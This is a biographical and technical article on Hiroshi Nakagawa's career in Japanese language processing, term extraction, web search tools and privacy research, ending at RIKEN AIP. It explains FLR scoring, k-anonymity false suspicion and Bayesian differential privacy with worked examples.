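# Hiroshi Nakagawa: from natural language processing to AI ethics at RIKEN AIP

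## Education and posts, 1975 to 2026

Hiroshi Nakagawa (中川裕志) is a Japanese computer scientist. He spent most of his career on natural language processing (NLP), getting computers to analyse and produce human language, and on information retrieval, finding the documents or facts in a collection that answer a request. After leaving the University of Tokyo in 2018, he headed research on AI, law and society at the Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (AIP), the AI centre of the Japanese research institute RIKEN. He came to ethics and law through questions of privacy, as an engineer with more than three decades of programming and language research.

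Most of the dates come from two records. The University of Tokyo's *平成29年度退職教員の紹介* ("Introducing the staff retiring in fiscal 2017") contains a short CV with dates by month. KAKEN's *Nakagawa Hiroshi* is his entry in the public database of KAKENHI, Japan's public grants for academic research. Its researcher number for him, 20134893, distinguishes him from several researchers with similar names. KAKEN takes past posts from grant records and dates them only by fiscal year, which in Japan runs from April to March. It lists no post for him between 1989 and 1992, when, according to the university, he was teaching in Yokohama. Gaps and start or end dates in KAKEN are therefore weak evidence about his career. In the table, the rows up to 2018 follow the university and the later ones follow KAKEN.

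| From | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| April 1980 | Lecturer | Yokohama National University, Faculty of Engineering |
| April 1981 | Associate professor | Yokohama National University, Faculty of Engineering |
| May 1995 | Professor | Yokohama National University, Faculty of Engineering |
| August 1999 (to March 2018) | Professor | University of Tokyo, Information Technology Center |
| Fiscal 2018–2019 | Group director | RIKEN AIP |
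| Fiscal 2019–2024 | Team leader | RIKEN AIP |
| Fiscal 2025 | Team director | RIKEN AIP |
| Fiscal 2026 | Visiting senior scientist (客員主管研究員) | RIKEN AIP |

### Yokohama and Tokyo

Nakagawa earned all his degrees in engineering at the University of Tokyo: a bachelor's in March 1975, a master's in March 1977 and a doctorate in March 1980. He started at Yokohama in April 1980 and stayed for nineteen years.

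His first grants there had more to do with logic than with text. In 1985, according to KAKEN, he led a project on learning procedures by transforming programs in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of logical facts and rules. His next project, in 1986 and 1987, was on learning concepts with non-monotonic logic, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. For example, a bird presumably flies, until one learns that it is a penguin. People also reason this way when they read, and in 1987 Nakagawa had a grant for common-sense reasoning in language understanding. In 1985 and 1986 he also belonged to a project on fast encryption and digital signatures led by Hideki Imai, though this is too little evidence to trace his privacy research, a quarter of a century later, back to that project.

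In the 1990s his work turned mainly to language. Between 1993 and 1996 he led a series of grants on systems to understand connected Japanese text. The early ones focused on auxiliary verbs and particles, especially the particles that join clauses, as "because" and "although" do in English. These words have little content of their own, but a program needs them to work out how one statement relates to the next. In 1994 and 1995 he also led an international project comparing how much the meaning of English and Japanese sentences depends on the situation. By 1997 he had moved on to searching technical manuals, which was a more practical problem and the closest to his work in Tokyo on term extraction (automatically finding a field's technical terms in text).

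In August 1999 Nakagawa joined the University of Tokyo's Information Technology Center as a professor. The center runs the university's shared computing, including its network and supercomputers, and also does research. He belonged to the 学術情報研究部門, roughly the "academic information research division". The division suited his work on text retrieval, since scholarly information is the material of digital libraries and search engines. His grants in the first decade also fit the division well. They covered extracting terms, mining knowledge from web pages, and rewriting text for easy reading on a mobile phone.

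The University of Tokyo's retirement notice gave his fields as "artificial intelligence, privacy protection" and left out language processing. The two books it lists, a 1984 computer engineering textbook and a 2015 machine-learning volume in the university's engineering series, are not about language either. The notice alone gives a misleading picture of his career. KAKEN lists "natural language processing" as the first keyword for the projects he led and privacy protection as the seventh.

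KAKEN lists 38 projects, of which Nakagawa led 23. His last grant for general machine learning began in 2009. All the projects he began leading after that, in 2012, 2014 and 2015, concerned privacy. The two descriptions are therefore consistent, since the notice describes his work as of 2018 and the keywords cover his whole career. He had changed subject well before he moved to RIKEN, so the move cannot have caused his turn to the protection of personal data.

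The last grant he led and his Tokyo chair both ended with fiscal 2017. He has since taken part in three more grants: one on anonymisation, led by Hiroaki Kikuchi of Meiji University, and two on death and personal data in a networked society, led by Akiko Orita of Kanto Gakuin University.

The retirement notice gives Nakagawa's title as professor (教授), not professor emeritus (名誉教授), and KAKEN and RIKEN list only his RIKEN titles for the years since. He may still hold the emeritus title, because Japanese universities confer it separately after a professor has left, and a retirement notice would not normally mention it. The record supports describing him as a "former professor at the University of Tokyo".

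### What RIKEN AIP was for

Japan's education and science ministry (MEXT) funded AIP as the research base of a ten-year project on AI, big data, the internet of things and cybersecurity. The centre opened in April 2016. RIKEN AIP's *Annual Report FY2024* (2025) dates the centre's full operation to fiscal 2017, when it had its new office in Nihonbashi, central Tokyo.

AIP was one of three national centres, each under a different ministry. Its director, Masashi Sugiyama (杉山, 2017), explained the division of labour in an August 2017 magazine column, *理化学研究所革新知能統合研究センターの挑戦* ("The challenge of the RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project"). The industry ministry's centre would concentrate on industrial uses, and the communications ministry's institute, NICT, on language processing and brain research. AIP would focus on mathematical fundamentals and build on them to develop the next generation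 of AI techniques for science and society.

NICT therefore seemed the natural place for an NLP specialist, but AIP also did language research. It had three teams working on text (RIKEN AIP, 2021), one of which extracted knowledge from scientific papers, work similar to what Nakagawa had done in Tokyo. All three were in the Goal-Oriented Technology Research Group, which applied AI to particular problems. A second group, Generic Technology, worked on the theory of machine learning. Nakagawa belonged to the third, the Artificial Intelligence in Society Research Group.

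This third group existed because AIP had a duty beyond technology. The RIKEN AIP report lists five tasks for the centre:

- developing basic AI techniques
- speeding up scientific research
- solving social problems
- analysing the ethical, legal and social issues that AI raises
- training researchers and data scientists

The society group handled the fourth task. In its 2021 brochure, RIKEN AIP gave the group two jobs, analysing the effects of AI on society and making proposals about institutions and rules. The group had seven units at that time. Some studied ethics or public attitudes to robots, while others built security software or combined economic data. Nakagawa's unit was the AI Utilization in Society and Legal System Team, which covered AI ethics, privacy and the law on both. After a separate Information Law Team closed in March 2020, his was the only team at AIP whose name referred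 to law.

In August 2025 RIKEN AIP listed fourteen members of the team, all with visiting titles except Nakagawa. Two of the visitors, Kikuchi and Takehito Utsuro of the University of Tsukuba, had worked with him on earlier grants. Utsuro had led three projects on multilingual web text with Nakagawa as a member.

### When he joined, and what his titles meant

The start date is less certain than the table suggests. RIKEN AIP's *Organization* page dates the team to October 2016 and the society group to January 2017, both before Nakagawa left Tokyo, but does not name their first heads. KAKEN lists him at Tokyo up to fiscal 2017 and at RIKEN from fiscal 2018. The team's own page also suggests a fiscal 2018 start, since its yearly research posters begin that year and its oldest news item is from October 2018.

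The records first list him at AIP in 2018, and the evidence suggests that he arrived that spring or summer, directly after retiring. It doesn't rule out an earlier, part-time post, because KAKEN lists researchers under the institution through which they hold their grants, and a Tokyo professor with a second position at RIKEN could easily appear there under Tokyo alone.

Nakagawa was at first a group director at RIKEN AIP, apparently of the Artificial Intelligence in Society Research Group, whose page has a news item of 28 January 2019 about a keynote by "Group Director Nakagawa". KAKEN lists him as both "group director" and "team leader" for fiscal 2019, so he probably became a team leader during that year. By April 2021 the group director was Koiti Hasida, a researcher on language and personal data.

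Hasida held both posts at once, running the group and one of its teams, and the directors of AIP's other two groups did the same in theirs. Nakagawa may well have held both in 2018, in which case he kept one of them in 2019 rather than moving to a new job. Neither KAKEN nor RIKEN gives a reason for the change.

Nakagawa's title changed from team leader to team director because RIKEN AIP renamed the post. In the Japanese version of his KAKEN entry, *中川 裕志*, as it stood in July 2025, he is listed as チームディレクター (team director) for fiscal 2025 and チームリーダー (team leader) before that. Every head of a team is a "leader" in the 2021 brochure and a "team director" in the centre's July 2025 brochure, including people who had run the same team throughout. Hasida, for example, is listed in KAKEN as team leader up to fiscal 2024, and he too appears as team director in 2025. Nakagawa had the same team before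 and after the change, so a CV that lists the two titles as separate appointments would mislead.

### The reorganisation of April 2026

The ministry's ten-year project ended with fiscal 2025. In the July 2025 brochure Sugiyama announced that RIKEN AIP would carry on regardless, and promised continued attention to "fairness, safety, legal systems, and governance". Nine months later the centre had a new structure. The brochure that RIKEN AIP issued in April 2026 has three groups:

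- Mathematical Intelligence, for the theory of machine learning
- Domain Intelligence, for AI combined with scientific and other specialist knowledge
- Physical Intelligence, for robots and other systems that act in the real world

RIKEN AIP lists the society group as closed in March 2026, along with eight teams, including Nakagawa's. Neither he nor his team appears in the new brochure.

Three of the society group's six remaining units closed that month: Nakagawa's, Hasida's team on decentralised data, and Osamu Sakura's team on science and society. The other three moved into the new groups. They are the AI Security and Privacy Team, the AI Safety and Reliability Unit, and a team that merges business and economic data.

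The technical side survived, most clearly in the Safety and Reliability Unit, whose head, Hiromi Arai, wrote papers on anonymisation with Nakagawa. The unit's 2025 entry described plans for interdisciplinary research with the social sciences and humanities. The 2026 entry still covers privacy and fairness, but the methods come from machine learning, computer security and the study of how people use computers. No team in the RIKEN AIP brochure has law or ethics as its main subject. In his new message, Sugiyama treats safety as a matter for mathematical research and doesn't mention legal systems or governance. Individual researchers may still work on these subjects. The privacy engineering that Nakagawa took up in Tokyo has successors at AIP, but no named unit with its own head continues his legal research.

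KAKEN lists Nakagawa's current post, for fiscal 2026, as visiting senior scientist at AIP, and again gives no reason for the change.

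## Extracting terms and searching text

Nakagawa worked on logic before turning to language. Under his 1986–87 grant he built a program that learned new concepts by repairing contradictions in its knowledge base. For example, the fact that penguins do not fly contradicts the rule that birds do. According to KAKEN's summary of the project, the program first traces the contradiction to the rule that caused it. It then adds an exception to that rule, so that birds fly unless they are abnormal in some respect. Finally, it defines the exception explicitly using circumscription, John McCarthy's technique of assuming no more exceptions than the facts require. In a knowledge base arranged as a hierarchy of kinds, this definition becomes a new concept, here something like "flightless bird".

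The first step required the most computation because a contradiction can have many possible causes. Nakagawa shortened the search by listing in advance, for a few special predicates, which statements could not both be true. According to KAKEN's *1986 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report*, he also distinguished two kinds of negation. For ordinary reasoning, he kept Prolog's usual convention of treating a statement as false when it cannot be proved, and he used explicit negation only to detect contradictions. The report's publication list includes a paper by Tatsunori Mori (森辰則), later his co-author on term extraction.

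### Missing subjects

Reasoning of this kind matters for Japanese because speakers leave out whatever the listener can infer, often including the subject. For example, 太郎が怒ったので、謝った (*Tarō ga okotta node, ayamatta*) literally means "Because Taro got angry, apologised." An English translator has to add a subject, such as "I" or "she", but the second clause doesn't indicate which is right. Readers can still rule out Taro, because the particle *node* ("because") makes his anger the reason for the apology, and people usually apologise to the person who is angry.

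A discourse system must likewise detect that the second verb has no subject, use the particle to relate the two clauses, and apply some knowledge of how people behave. Even then, it needs the surrounding text to choose between "I" and "she". KAKEN's keywords for the projects Nakagawa led include ellipsis, viewpoint and causality.

Missing subjects are easier to identify in technical manuals, where they are usually either the user or the machine. Mori led grants on extracting knowledge from manuals in 1994 and 1995, with Nakagawa as a member, so this work overlapped with the discourse projects. By 1997 the aim had shifted to retrieval, and Nakagawa's keywords from this period include hypertext and the extraction of index terms. A program that links a manual's pages or builds its index first has to find the words that a reader would look up.

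### Scoring a term by its neighbours

In *Experimental Evaluation of Ranking and Selection Methods in Term Extraction* (2000), Nakagawa used five Japanese manuals: three for language software, one for a Mitsubishi video recorder and one for Sony's PlayStation. Three people who knew the products picked out the important terms, from 39 in the PlayStation manual to 259 in the video recorder's. Nakagawa scored each noun by the number of different nouns that appeared directly before and after it in compounds. He compared this with C-value, a rival score by Katerina Frantzi and Sophia Ananiadou, and found little difference in recall (the share of the true terms that a method finds) or precision (the share of its finds that are true terms).

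The two scores reflect different ideas of what a term is. C-value mainly measures how stable a phrase is, so "Wall Street" gets a low score if it appears almost only inside "Wall Street Journal". Nakagawa wanted to measure termhood, which is how closely a word is tied to the concepts of a field. He argued that writers who use a noun for a key concept not only repeat it but also build new compounds from it. About 85% of technical terms are compound nouns, formed from a much smaller number of simple nouns.

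Nakagawa and Mori, in *A Simple but Powerful Automatic Term Extraction Method* (2002), generalised the score and added the frequency of the whole term. In the Japanese version of the work, Yumoto, Mori and Nakagawa, in *Term Extraction Based on Occurrence and Concatenation Frequency*, call the result FLR. For a compound CN made of L simple nouns N₁ to N_L, it is:

FLR(CN) = f(CN) × [(LN(N₁)+1)(RN(N₁)+1) × … × (LN(N_L)+1)(RN(N_L)+1)]^(1/2L)

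LN(N) is the number of times another noun comes directly before N in a compound, and RN(N) is the number of times one comes directly after it. f(CN) is the number of times the compound appears outside any longer compound. Adding 1 keeps the score from being zero when a noun has no neighbour on one side. The root turns the product into a geometric mean, so a long compound doesn't score higher merely because it has more parts. Nakagawa and Mori also tried counting each different neighbour only once, as in the earlier score, and giving extra weight to frequent pairs, but plain counts worked best.

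Here is an example with invented counts, for a small collection of papers on speech technology:

| Phrase (invented) | Times it stands on its own |
|---|---|
| speech recognition | 5 |
| speech recognition error | 5 |
| speech signal | 7 |
| face recognition | 1 |
| conference paper | 8 |

No noun comes before "speech", and a noun follows it 17 times ("recognition" ten times and "signal" seven). "Recognition" has a noun before it 11 times and after it 5 times. Adding one to each count and multiplying gives 1 × 18 × 12 × 6 = 1,296 for "speech recognition". The fourth root is 6, and multiplying it by 5, the number of times the term stands on its own, gives a score of 30. For "conference paper", the product is 1 × 9 × 9 × 1 = 81 and the fourth root is 3. The term stands on its own 8 times, so its score is 24. "Speech recognition" ranks higher, although it stands on its own less often, because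 its parts also appear in other compounds.

C-value would rank "speech recognition" and "conference paper" the other way round. The original formula gives a score of zero to any term made of one noun, so Nakagawa and Mori tested a modified version, MC-value. It takes a phrase's total frequency, subtracts the average number of times the phrase occurs inside each longer phrase that contains it, and multiplies the result by the number of nouns in the phrase. "Speech recognition" gets 2 × (10 − 5) = 10, and "conference paper" gets 2 × 8 = 16.

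### What the test showed

The test material came from NTCIR-1, a Japanese evaluation workshop held in 1999. It consisted of 1,870 conference abstracts on computing and communications, with 8,834 correct terms that people had collected by hand. Taking every unbroken run of nouns as a candidate gave 16,708 candidates to rank. Yumoto and colleagues reported precision for each successive thousand, alongside the two best teams from the workshop:

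| Candidates, by rank | FLR | MC-value | Team N1 | Team N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 77.3% | 75.4% | 70.5% | 74.4% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 63.5% | 70.7% | 60.7% | 58.4% |
| 2,001–3,000 | 56.2% | 64.0% | 61.8% | 51.8% |

FLR led at the top of the list, but by only 19 correct terms in the first thousand. MC-value overtook it after about 1,400 candidates. The workshop's rules kept the teams anonymous. Nakagawa's group had entered with the method described in *Japanese Term Extraction*, so one of the two teams' systems may be his own earlier one.

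In the journal version of the Japanese paper, Nakagawa, Yumoto and Mori (2003) report that FLR was best again beyond 12,000 candidates. This second lead means little, because FLR found 7,081 correct terms among the top 15,000 and MC-value found 7,068, and by then both had accepted nearly every candidate. Nakagawa and Mori point out that no workshop entrant had found more than 6,536 correct terms in its top 16,000. Since all their scoring methods beat that figure, the advantage must come mostly from how they chose candidates, in text that the organisers had already tagged by hand, rather than from the formula.

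The methods differ more clearly in their errors. Yumoto and colleagues printed the fifteen highest-ranked candidates for each score. Five of MC-value's were wrong, all of them words common in academic abstracts, such as "research", "method" and "this paper". FLR had two wrong, "support" and "structure". Of FLR's top 3,000 candidates, 2,840 were correct terms or contained one, compared with 2,531 for MC-value. FLR was therefore better for a short list such as an index, and MC-value for a glossary of several thousand exact terms. Neither method could find terms joined by the particle *no* ("of"), because the candidates consisted only of nouns.

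### Gensen Web

FLR needs only the text itself, whereas the usual way of finding keywords compares a document with a large collection to see which words are unusually common in it. Nakagawa's lecture slides on term extraction describe a tool, Gensen Web (言選Web), that could therefore pick out and rank the important terms of a single web page. The slides also cover Chinese, for which the program could build terms from either words or single characters. Using characters avoids dividing the text into words first, which is difficult in a language written without spaces.

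The tool remained available after the research project ended. In July 2012 the Language Grid, a Kyoto-based service for sharing language software, registered *Gensen Web (Ja)*, naming Nakagawa, Akira Maeda and Hiroyuki Kojima as copyright holders. It offered the tool as a web service for non-profit and research use. A second version handled English, Spanish, French, Italian, Finnish and Swedish. The Language Grid lists the status of both as "Run", but the entries date from 2012 and are poor evidence that either still works.

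Other researchers continued to use the formula. In *Technical Term Extraction Method Using Community Feature of Terms* (2014), Ishibashi, Minamide and colleagues compared their own method with FLR and other methods. In 2018, Kimura and colleagues at Doshisha University proposed a new method that built on FLR.

### Searching the web for usage, spellings and people

In Tokyo, Nakagawa also used the web as a very large body of text. *A Multilingual Usage Consultation Tool Based on Internet Searching* (Tanaka-Ishii and Nakagawa, 2005) describes Kiwi, a tool for language learners. A learner unsure of a phrase could type "catch * with", for example, and Kiwi would send the query to the search engine AltaVista, collect up to 1,000 extracts and rank the words that filled the gap.

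When the gap comes at the end of a phrase, the program has to find where the missing word ends, and Japanese and Chinese have no spaces between words. Kiwi counted how many different characters followed each point in the text. This number falls with each letter inside a word, since little besides "l" can follow "internationa". It rises again after a complete word, so Kiwi cut there. The idea is similar to FLR's, but uses characters instead of nouns. Kiwi needed plenty of data, because from just one "international" and one "intention" it would extract "inte" as a word.

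Tanaka-Ishii and Nakagawa tested Kiwi on fixed phrases in English, Japanese and French with one word removed. The right word was among Kiwi's first ten suggestions more than 90% of the time. It was Kiwi's first suggestion about twice as often as it appeared in AltaVista's top result. In a separate test, users needed 1.0 minute and 3.4 clicks per question with Kiwi, and 1.4 minutes and 7.0 clicks with AltaVista.

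Spelling also made searching difficult, because Japanese loanwords, written in the katakana script, often have several spellings. In *Automatic Construction of Japanese KATAKANA Variant List from Large Corpus* (2004), Masuyama, Sekine and Nakagawa found six spellings of "spaghetti" in 38 years of newspaper articles. The most common spelling accounted for only 44% of the pages that Google returned for all six. Their program first paired words whose spellings differed by a few small changes, then compared the articles in which the words appeared. This comparison distinguished words such as "wave" and "web", which look alike in katakana but occur in different contexts. It failed to distinguish "cart" from "card", because newspapers used both in articles about customers and about sport. On a sample of 500 pairs, the program achieved 97.4% recall and 89.1% precision.

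The authors had set the weight of each spelling change by hand. In *Web-based acquisition of Japanese katakana variants*, Masuyama and Nakagawa (2005) calculated the weights from web data instead and reached 98.6% recall and 86.3% precision. The automatic weights worked almost as well as the manual ones, and nobody had to revise the rules as new loanwords appeared.

The third problem was that a search for a person's name can return pages about several people. A program must group the pages so that each group describes one person. Names of organisations, web addresses and distinctive compound nouns are reliable clues, but many pages about the same person have none in common, so that person's pages end up in several groups. Nakagawa worked with Ikeda, Ono and others on a system that first groups pages by these reliable clues, then extracts weaker but more common clues from the groups and uses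 them to sort the pages again. *Person name disambiguation by bootstrapping* (2010) presents the full system, which scored higher than the best systems at the most recent Web People Search workshop, the field's shared test. The paper cites Nakagawa and Mori's work on term extraction, the likely source of its compound-noun clues.

These results were good for their time, when researchers had to design a separate score or set of clues for each task. Pretrained language models have since replaced much of that design work. For example, a 2024 paper that cites *Person name disambiguation by bootstrapping* describes a system that uses them to distinguish authors with the same name.

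### Machine learning

The work on names also led towards statistical machine learning. Nakagawa published an earlier version in 2008 with his student Issei Sato, Shingo Ono and Minoru Yoshida. It used "latent topics", groups of related words that a program infers from the text without anyone labelling them. From 2009 to 2012 Nakagawa led a grant on using machine learning for the "long tail", the many items that each occur rarely. Simple counting works least well on these items, as Kiwi's "inte" shows. KAKEN's keywords for his projects include Bayesian statistics, which combines a few observations with prior expectations, and online learning, in which a model updates as each new example arrives.

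Maruzen published his textbook 機械学習 (*Machine Learning*) in 2015. By then Sato and Nakagawa were applying Bayesian methods to protecting personal data.

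## Protecting personal data

Nakagawa began working on privacy through machine learning. KAKEN lists two early papers under his "long tail" grant. The first, from 2011, covers link analysis, which ranks the members of a network by their connections. The second, written with Bin Yang in 2012, covers clustering, which sorts them into groups. The methods in both papers were meant to produce these results without exposing the underlying data. For example, two phone companies might want to analyse their customers' combined network without showing each other who calls whom.

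The first of his three privacy grants, in 2012 and 2013, dealt with databases whose records depend on one another. The second, in 2014 and 2015, dealt with a side effect of k-anonymity. The third and largest, from 2015 to 2017, had Kikuchi and Arai as co-investigators and applied privacy protection to information retrieval, his old field. It also used encryption, the subject of the project he had joined under Hideki Imai in 1985.

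### Hiding a search

A search engine normally has to read a query to answer it, so its operator learns what the user wants to know. This matters in patent search, one of the KAKEN keywords for the 2015–2017 grant, because a company's queries may reveal an unannounced product.

One defence is to hide the real query among dummy queries. The user's software might send "battery electrolyte" with two dummies, "bicycle brake" and "rice cooker lid", and discard the answers to the dummies. If all three look equally plausible, the operator has a one-in-three chance of guessing the real one. But an operator who knows that the user searched for batteries all last month will guess much better.

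Nakagawa's group found that an attacker who knows a user's past queries can still identify the real query among dummies 50% of the time, according to his annual report for fiscal 2017, *A Study of Privacy Protection in Information Retrieval*. The figure is hard to judge because the report does not give the number of dummies. A 50% rate would equal chance with one dummy per query but would be five times better than chance with nine.

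The other defence is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Suppose a database holds the numbers 12, 7 and 30, and a user wants the second. In a simple scheme, the retrieval takes four steps:

1. The user's software encrypts 0, 1 and 0 and sends them to the server. The encryption includes randomness, so even the two zeros look different.
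2. The server multiplies each encrypted number by the matching entry in the database.
3. It adds the products, still in encrypted form: 0 × 12 + 1 × 7 + 0 × 30.
4. The user decrypts the sum and gets 7.

The server carries out the search, but its operator can't tell which entry it returned. This adds computation, because the server has to process every entry for every request. Skipping one would show that the user did not want it. Real searches are harder, since users usually know a keyword rather than an entry's position.

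The project also dealt with the opposite need, finding out who supplied a suspicious record. Nakagawa's group split this power among three parties so that no single "Big Brother" could identify people. *Privacy and Social System Team* (2019), a poster by his RIKEN team, describes what is apparently the same system. An analyst sees all the data but not who provided them, while a separate discloser can identify providers but receives only the abnormal records. The encryption added at most some tens of milliseconds of delay. The protection fails if the analyst and the discloser work together.

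### False suspicion

Deleting the names from a medical table does not make it anonymous, because age, sex and postcode together may match only one person on a public list. Nakagawa and Sumino (2013), in *k-Anonymization of Locations and False Light*, put the chance of identifying someone this way at nearly 90% in the United States, where electoral rolls are public. Under k-anonymity, the publisher blurs these attributes until at least k people share every combination that appears in the table. Nakagawa and Sumino give an example with k = 4:

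| Person | Age | Sex | District | Where he was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30s | Male | Bunkyo | Consumer-loan shop |
| B | 30s | Male | Bunkyo | University |
| C | 30s | Male | Bunkyo | University |
| D | 30s | Male | Bunkyo | Hospital |

An employer who knows that a job applicant is in this table can't tell which row is his, so as far as the employer knows, there is a one-in-four chance that he visited the loan shop. If he is B, C or D, the original table would have shown that he didn't, so the blurring has put him under suspicion. Nakagawa and Sumino called this 濡れ衣 (*nureginu*), a false accusation.

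Nakagawa and Sumino saw the same harm in web search. By 2013, two people had sued Google because typing their names brought up search suggestions associated with crime. A Tokyo court ordered Google to stop in one case and rejected the other claim. Nakagawa and Sumino argued that separating people with the same name would solve the problem, but that the technology was not good enough. At the 2009 Web People Search workshop, the winner had scored only 0.81 out of 1, and Nakagawa's group had come second with 0.80.

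To measure suspicion, they imagined an observer who weighs a possible loss against the cost of avoiding it. An employer might reject an applicant once the risk of hiring someone ill exceeds the cost of finding another candidate. For a single calculating employer, suspicion jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold. People differ in their thresholds, so the model replaces the jump with an S-shaped curve:

suspicion = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(s/k − β)))

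Here s is the number of people in the group with the damaging attribute, β is the share at which suspicion reaches 0.5, and α sets how steeply suspicion rises. The main test used α = 30 and β = 0.25, which give each man in the table above a suspicion of 0.5.

A larger k lowers suspicion but blurs the data more. Sumino, Arai and Nakagawa (2015), in *Preventing A False Light Caused by k-anonymity with Dividing Databases*, proposed rearranging the groups instead. Their program starts from an ordinary k-anonymous table and picks the group with the highest share of sensitive records. It collects neighbouring groups, preferring those it can merge with the least loss of detail, until there is a group for each sensitive record. It then redistributes the records so that none of these groups has more than one sensitive record, and repeats the process until this is true of every group in the table.

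Nakagawa reported the results in the grant's final report, *Preventing A False Light Caused by k-anonymity with Mathematical Modling and Optimization* (2016). The test used 30,162 records from Adult, a standard public data set, with a random 5% marked as sensitive. Under Mondrian, an established method of k-anonymity, the highest suspicion in any group stayed at about 0.9 for every k from 3 to 10. With the new method, it was 0.9 at k = 3 but fell to 0.2 at k = 5 and to 0.01 or less at k = 10. Both methods lost about the same amount of detail.

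These figures come almost entirely from the assumed curve. Once each group of five has at most one sensitive record, s/k is 0.2 and the formula gives 0.18, whatever the data. The experiment therefore shows that the program can rearrange a realistic table with few drawbacks, but not how suspicious real employers would be. The results also depend heavily on β. Sumino and Nakagawa's earlier version for location data, *A method of k-anonynimity for protecting location privacy* (2014), gave a suspicion of 0.154 at k = 5 with β = 0.25, and 0.743 with β = 0.15.

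Rearranging also puts more people under slight suspicion. Suppose there are two groups of five, one with two sensitive records and the other with none. The three innocent people in the first group each have a suspicion of 0.99. After the program moves one sensitive record to the other group, eight innocent people each have a suspicion of 0.18. Total suspicion falls from about 3 to 1.5, but five of the eight were previously under no suspicion. If there are more sensitive records than groups, at least one group must contain more than one of them.

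Other refinements of k-anonymity don't remove the problem of false suspicion. l-diversity requires several different sensitive values in each group, so that an attacker can't learn someone's illness by finding their group. But if one member has a dangerous infection and two have colds, all three might be suspected of having the infection. t-closeness makes each group resemble the whole population, but Nakagawa and Sumino thought this would take groups of about a thousand for a rare disease. They also noticed that if everyone in a group has the damaging attribute, no one is falsely suspected. Preventing false suspicion can therefore conflict with keeping secrets.

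### When records depend on one another

Differential privacy takes a different approach. The publisher releases a statistic, such as a count, with random noise added. A randomised method M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two databases x and x′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible results:

Pr(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(x′) ∈ S)

A small ε means one record hardly changes the odds of any result. One person can change a count by at most 1, so adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε is enough to guarantee this. The distribution peaks sharply at zero, and the average error is 1/ε.

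The definition of differential privacy compares databases that differ in only one record. But relatives and friends tend to have similar infections, incomes and political views, so a change in one person's record may go with changes in others. *Composition Properties of Bayesian Differential Privacy* (2019) recounts Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala's earlier point that the privacy guarantee may not work as expected in such cases.

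Suppose the four members of a household are always either all infected or all healthy, and someone publishes the number infected with Laplace noise at ε = 0.5. The true count can only be 0 or 4, and the noise has a scale of 2, so a published value of 4 or more is e^(4/2) = e^2, or about 7.39, times as likely if Anna, one of the four, is infected. An attacker who had put her risk at 10% would now put it at 45%. Under the standard differential privacy bound, the result would multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, which would raise the estimate to only 15%.

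Yang, Sato and Nakagawa presented a stricter definition in 2015 at SIGMOD, a leading database conference. In the Japanese version, *Bayesian Differential Privacy on Correlated Data* (2017), they consider an attacker who wants to learn record xᵢ and already knows some set K of the other records. The method must satisfy, for every person i, every two values of that person's record, and every K:

Pr(M ∈ S | xᵢ, x_K) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M ∈ S | xᵢ′, x_K)

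Each side of the comparison averages over the records that the attacker does not know, weighted by how likely they are given the known ones. When Anna's status changes, the statuses of the rest of her household change too. To meet the new definition at ε = 0.5, the publisher must raise the noise scale from 2 to 8. That much noise makes a count between 0 and 4 useless, but an average error of 8 would hardly matter in a town of 50,000 made up of such households.

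An attacker who knows less beforehand can learn more from published data. Yang and colleagues show this with two people who have the same status 98% of the time, at ε = 0.1. An attacker who already knows one person's status is 98% sure of the other's, and a published value of 2 raises this only to 98.2%. The same value takes an attacker who knows neither status from 50% to 55%, a leak of almost 2ε. If the two people nearly always have opposite statuses, the true count is nearly always 1, and an attacker who knows neither status learns almost nothing. A publisher therefore has to check every possible attacker, and even for 30 people there are about 16 billion combinations of target and prior knowledge.

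To make this manageable, Yang and colleagues represent the data as a network in which heavier links mean stronger resemblance, and assume that the values follow a Gaussian distribution. They prove that the attacker who knows nothing always learns the most in this model, so they need to check only one attacker per person. When they applied the model to a Facebook network of 4,039 people, the person with the most links, 1,045, was also the most exposed.

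If the network is connected, the basic model requires n times the usual noise for n people, and Yang and colleagues concede that the results then have very little use. They reduce the noise by giving each record its own prior distribution, which weakens the assumed dependence, but the guarantee then relies on that prior. Their method also covers only sums and counts, excludes negative correlations, and assumes that everyone knows how the records are related.

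Standard differential privacy can be defended because it limits the effect of Anna's own record, which is what she needs to know when deciding whether to take part. If she withdraws from the survey, the count for the other three is still 0 or 3, and it can still multiply the odds about her by e^1.5, or 4.48. Most of the leak comes from her family's data, and she could not have prevented it by staying out. The Bayesian version is better for a publisher who wants to know how much the release will reveal about her.

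Researchers have continued to work on the problem. *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, introduces a rival definition, "dependent differential privacy". The underlying research covers correlations between pairs of records and leaves larger groups for later work. In *Balancing Privacy and Utility in Correlated Data*, Lange, Guerra-Balboa and colleagues return to the Bayesian definition and warn that standard measures often underestimate the leak.

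### The PWS Cup

Companies that want to sell or share individual records can't use a noisy count. Japan's revised privacy law, in force since May 2017, lets them pass on "anonymously processed information" (匿名加工情報) without the consent of the people concerned, under certain conditions. *匿名加工・再識別コンテストにおける安全性指標の社会実装に向けた検討* ("Towards practical use of safety measures from the anonymisation and re-identification contest"; Kuromasa, Oguri and Matsui, 2017) quotes the legal definition, which requires that it be impossible to identify a specific person from the data or restore the original. The law did not settle how much processing is enough, and in 2019 Nakagawa still considered the technical standard unclear.

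The PWS Cup, an annual contest that began in 2015, tests anonymisation methods by experiment. Each team anonymises a data set while keeping it useful, then tries to re-identify people in the other teams' versions. Nakagawa helped to organise the contest and also competed in it. His team came first of fifteen in 2016, when the data set was a year of individual purchases. It grouped customers with similar purchases and randomised the data within each group, so that an attacker could not tell the members apart. In 2017 the team won an award for its technical interpretation of the official rules on anonymisation.

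Scoring the entries proved as hard as anonymising the data. A team could assign customer A's complete history to B, B's to C and so on. Attackers who matched each history to its real owner would then be marked wrong, and all the totals would stay accurate, even though every history was still readable. *How to Handle Excessively Anonymized Datasets* (2018), which Nakagawa wrote with Ryo Nojima and other organisers, addresses entries that exploit the rules in this way.

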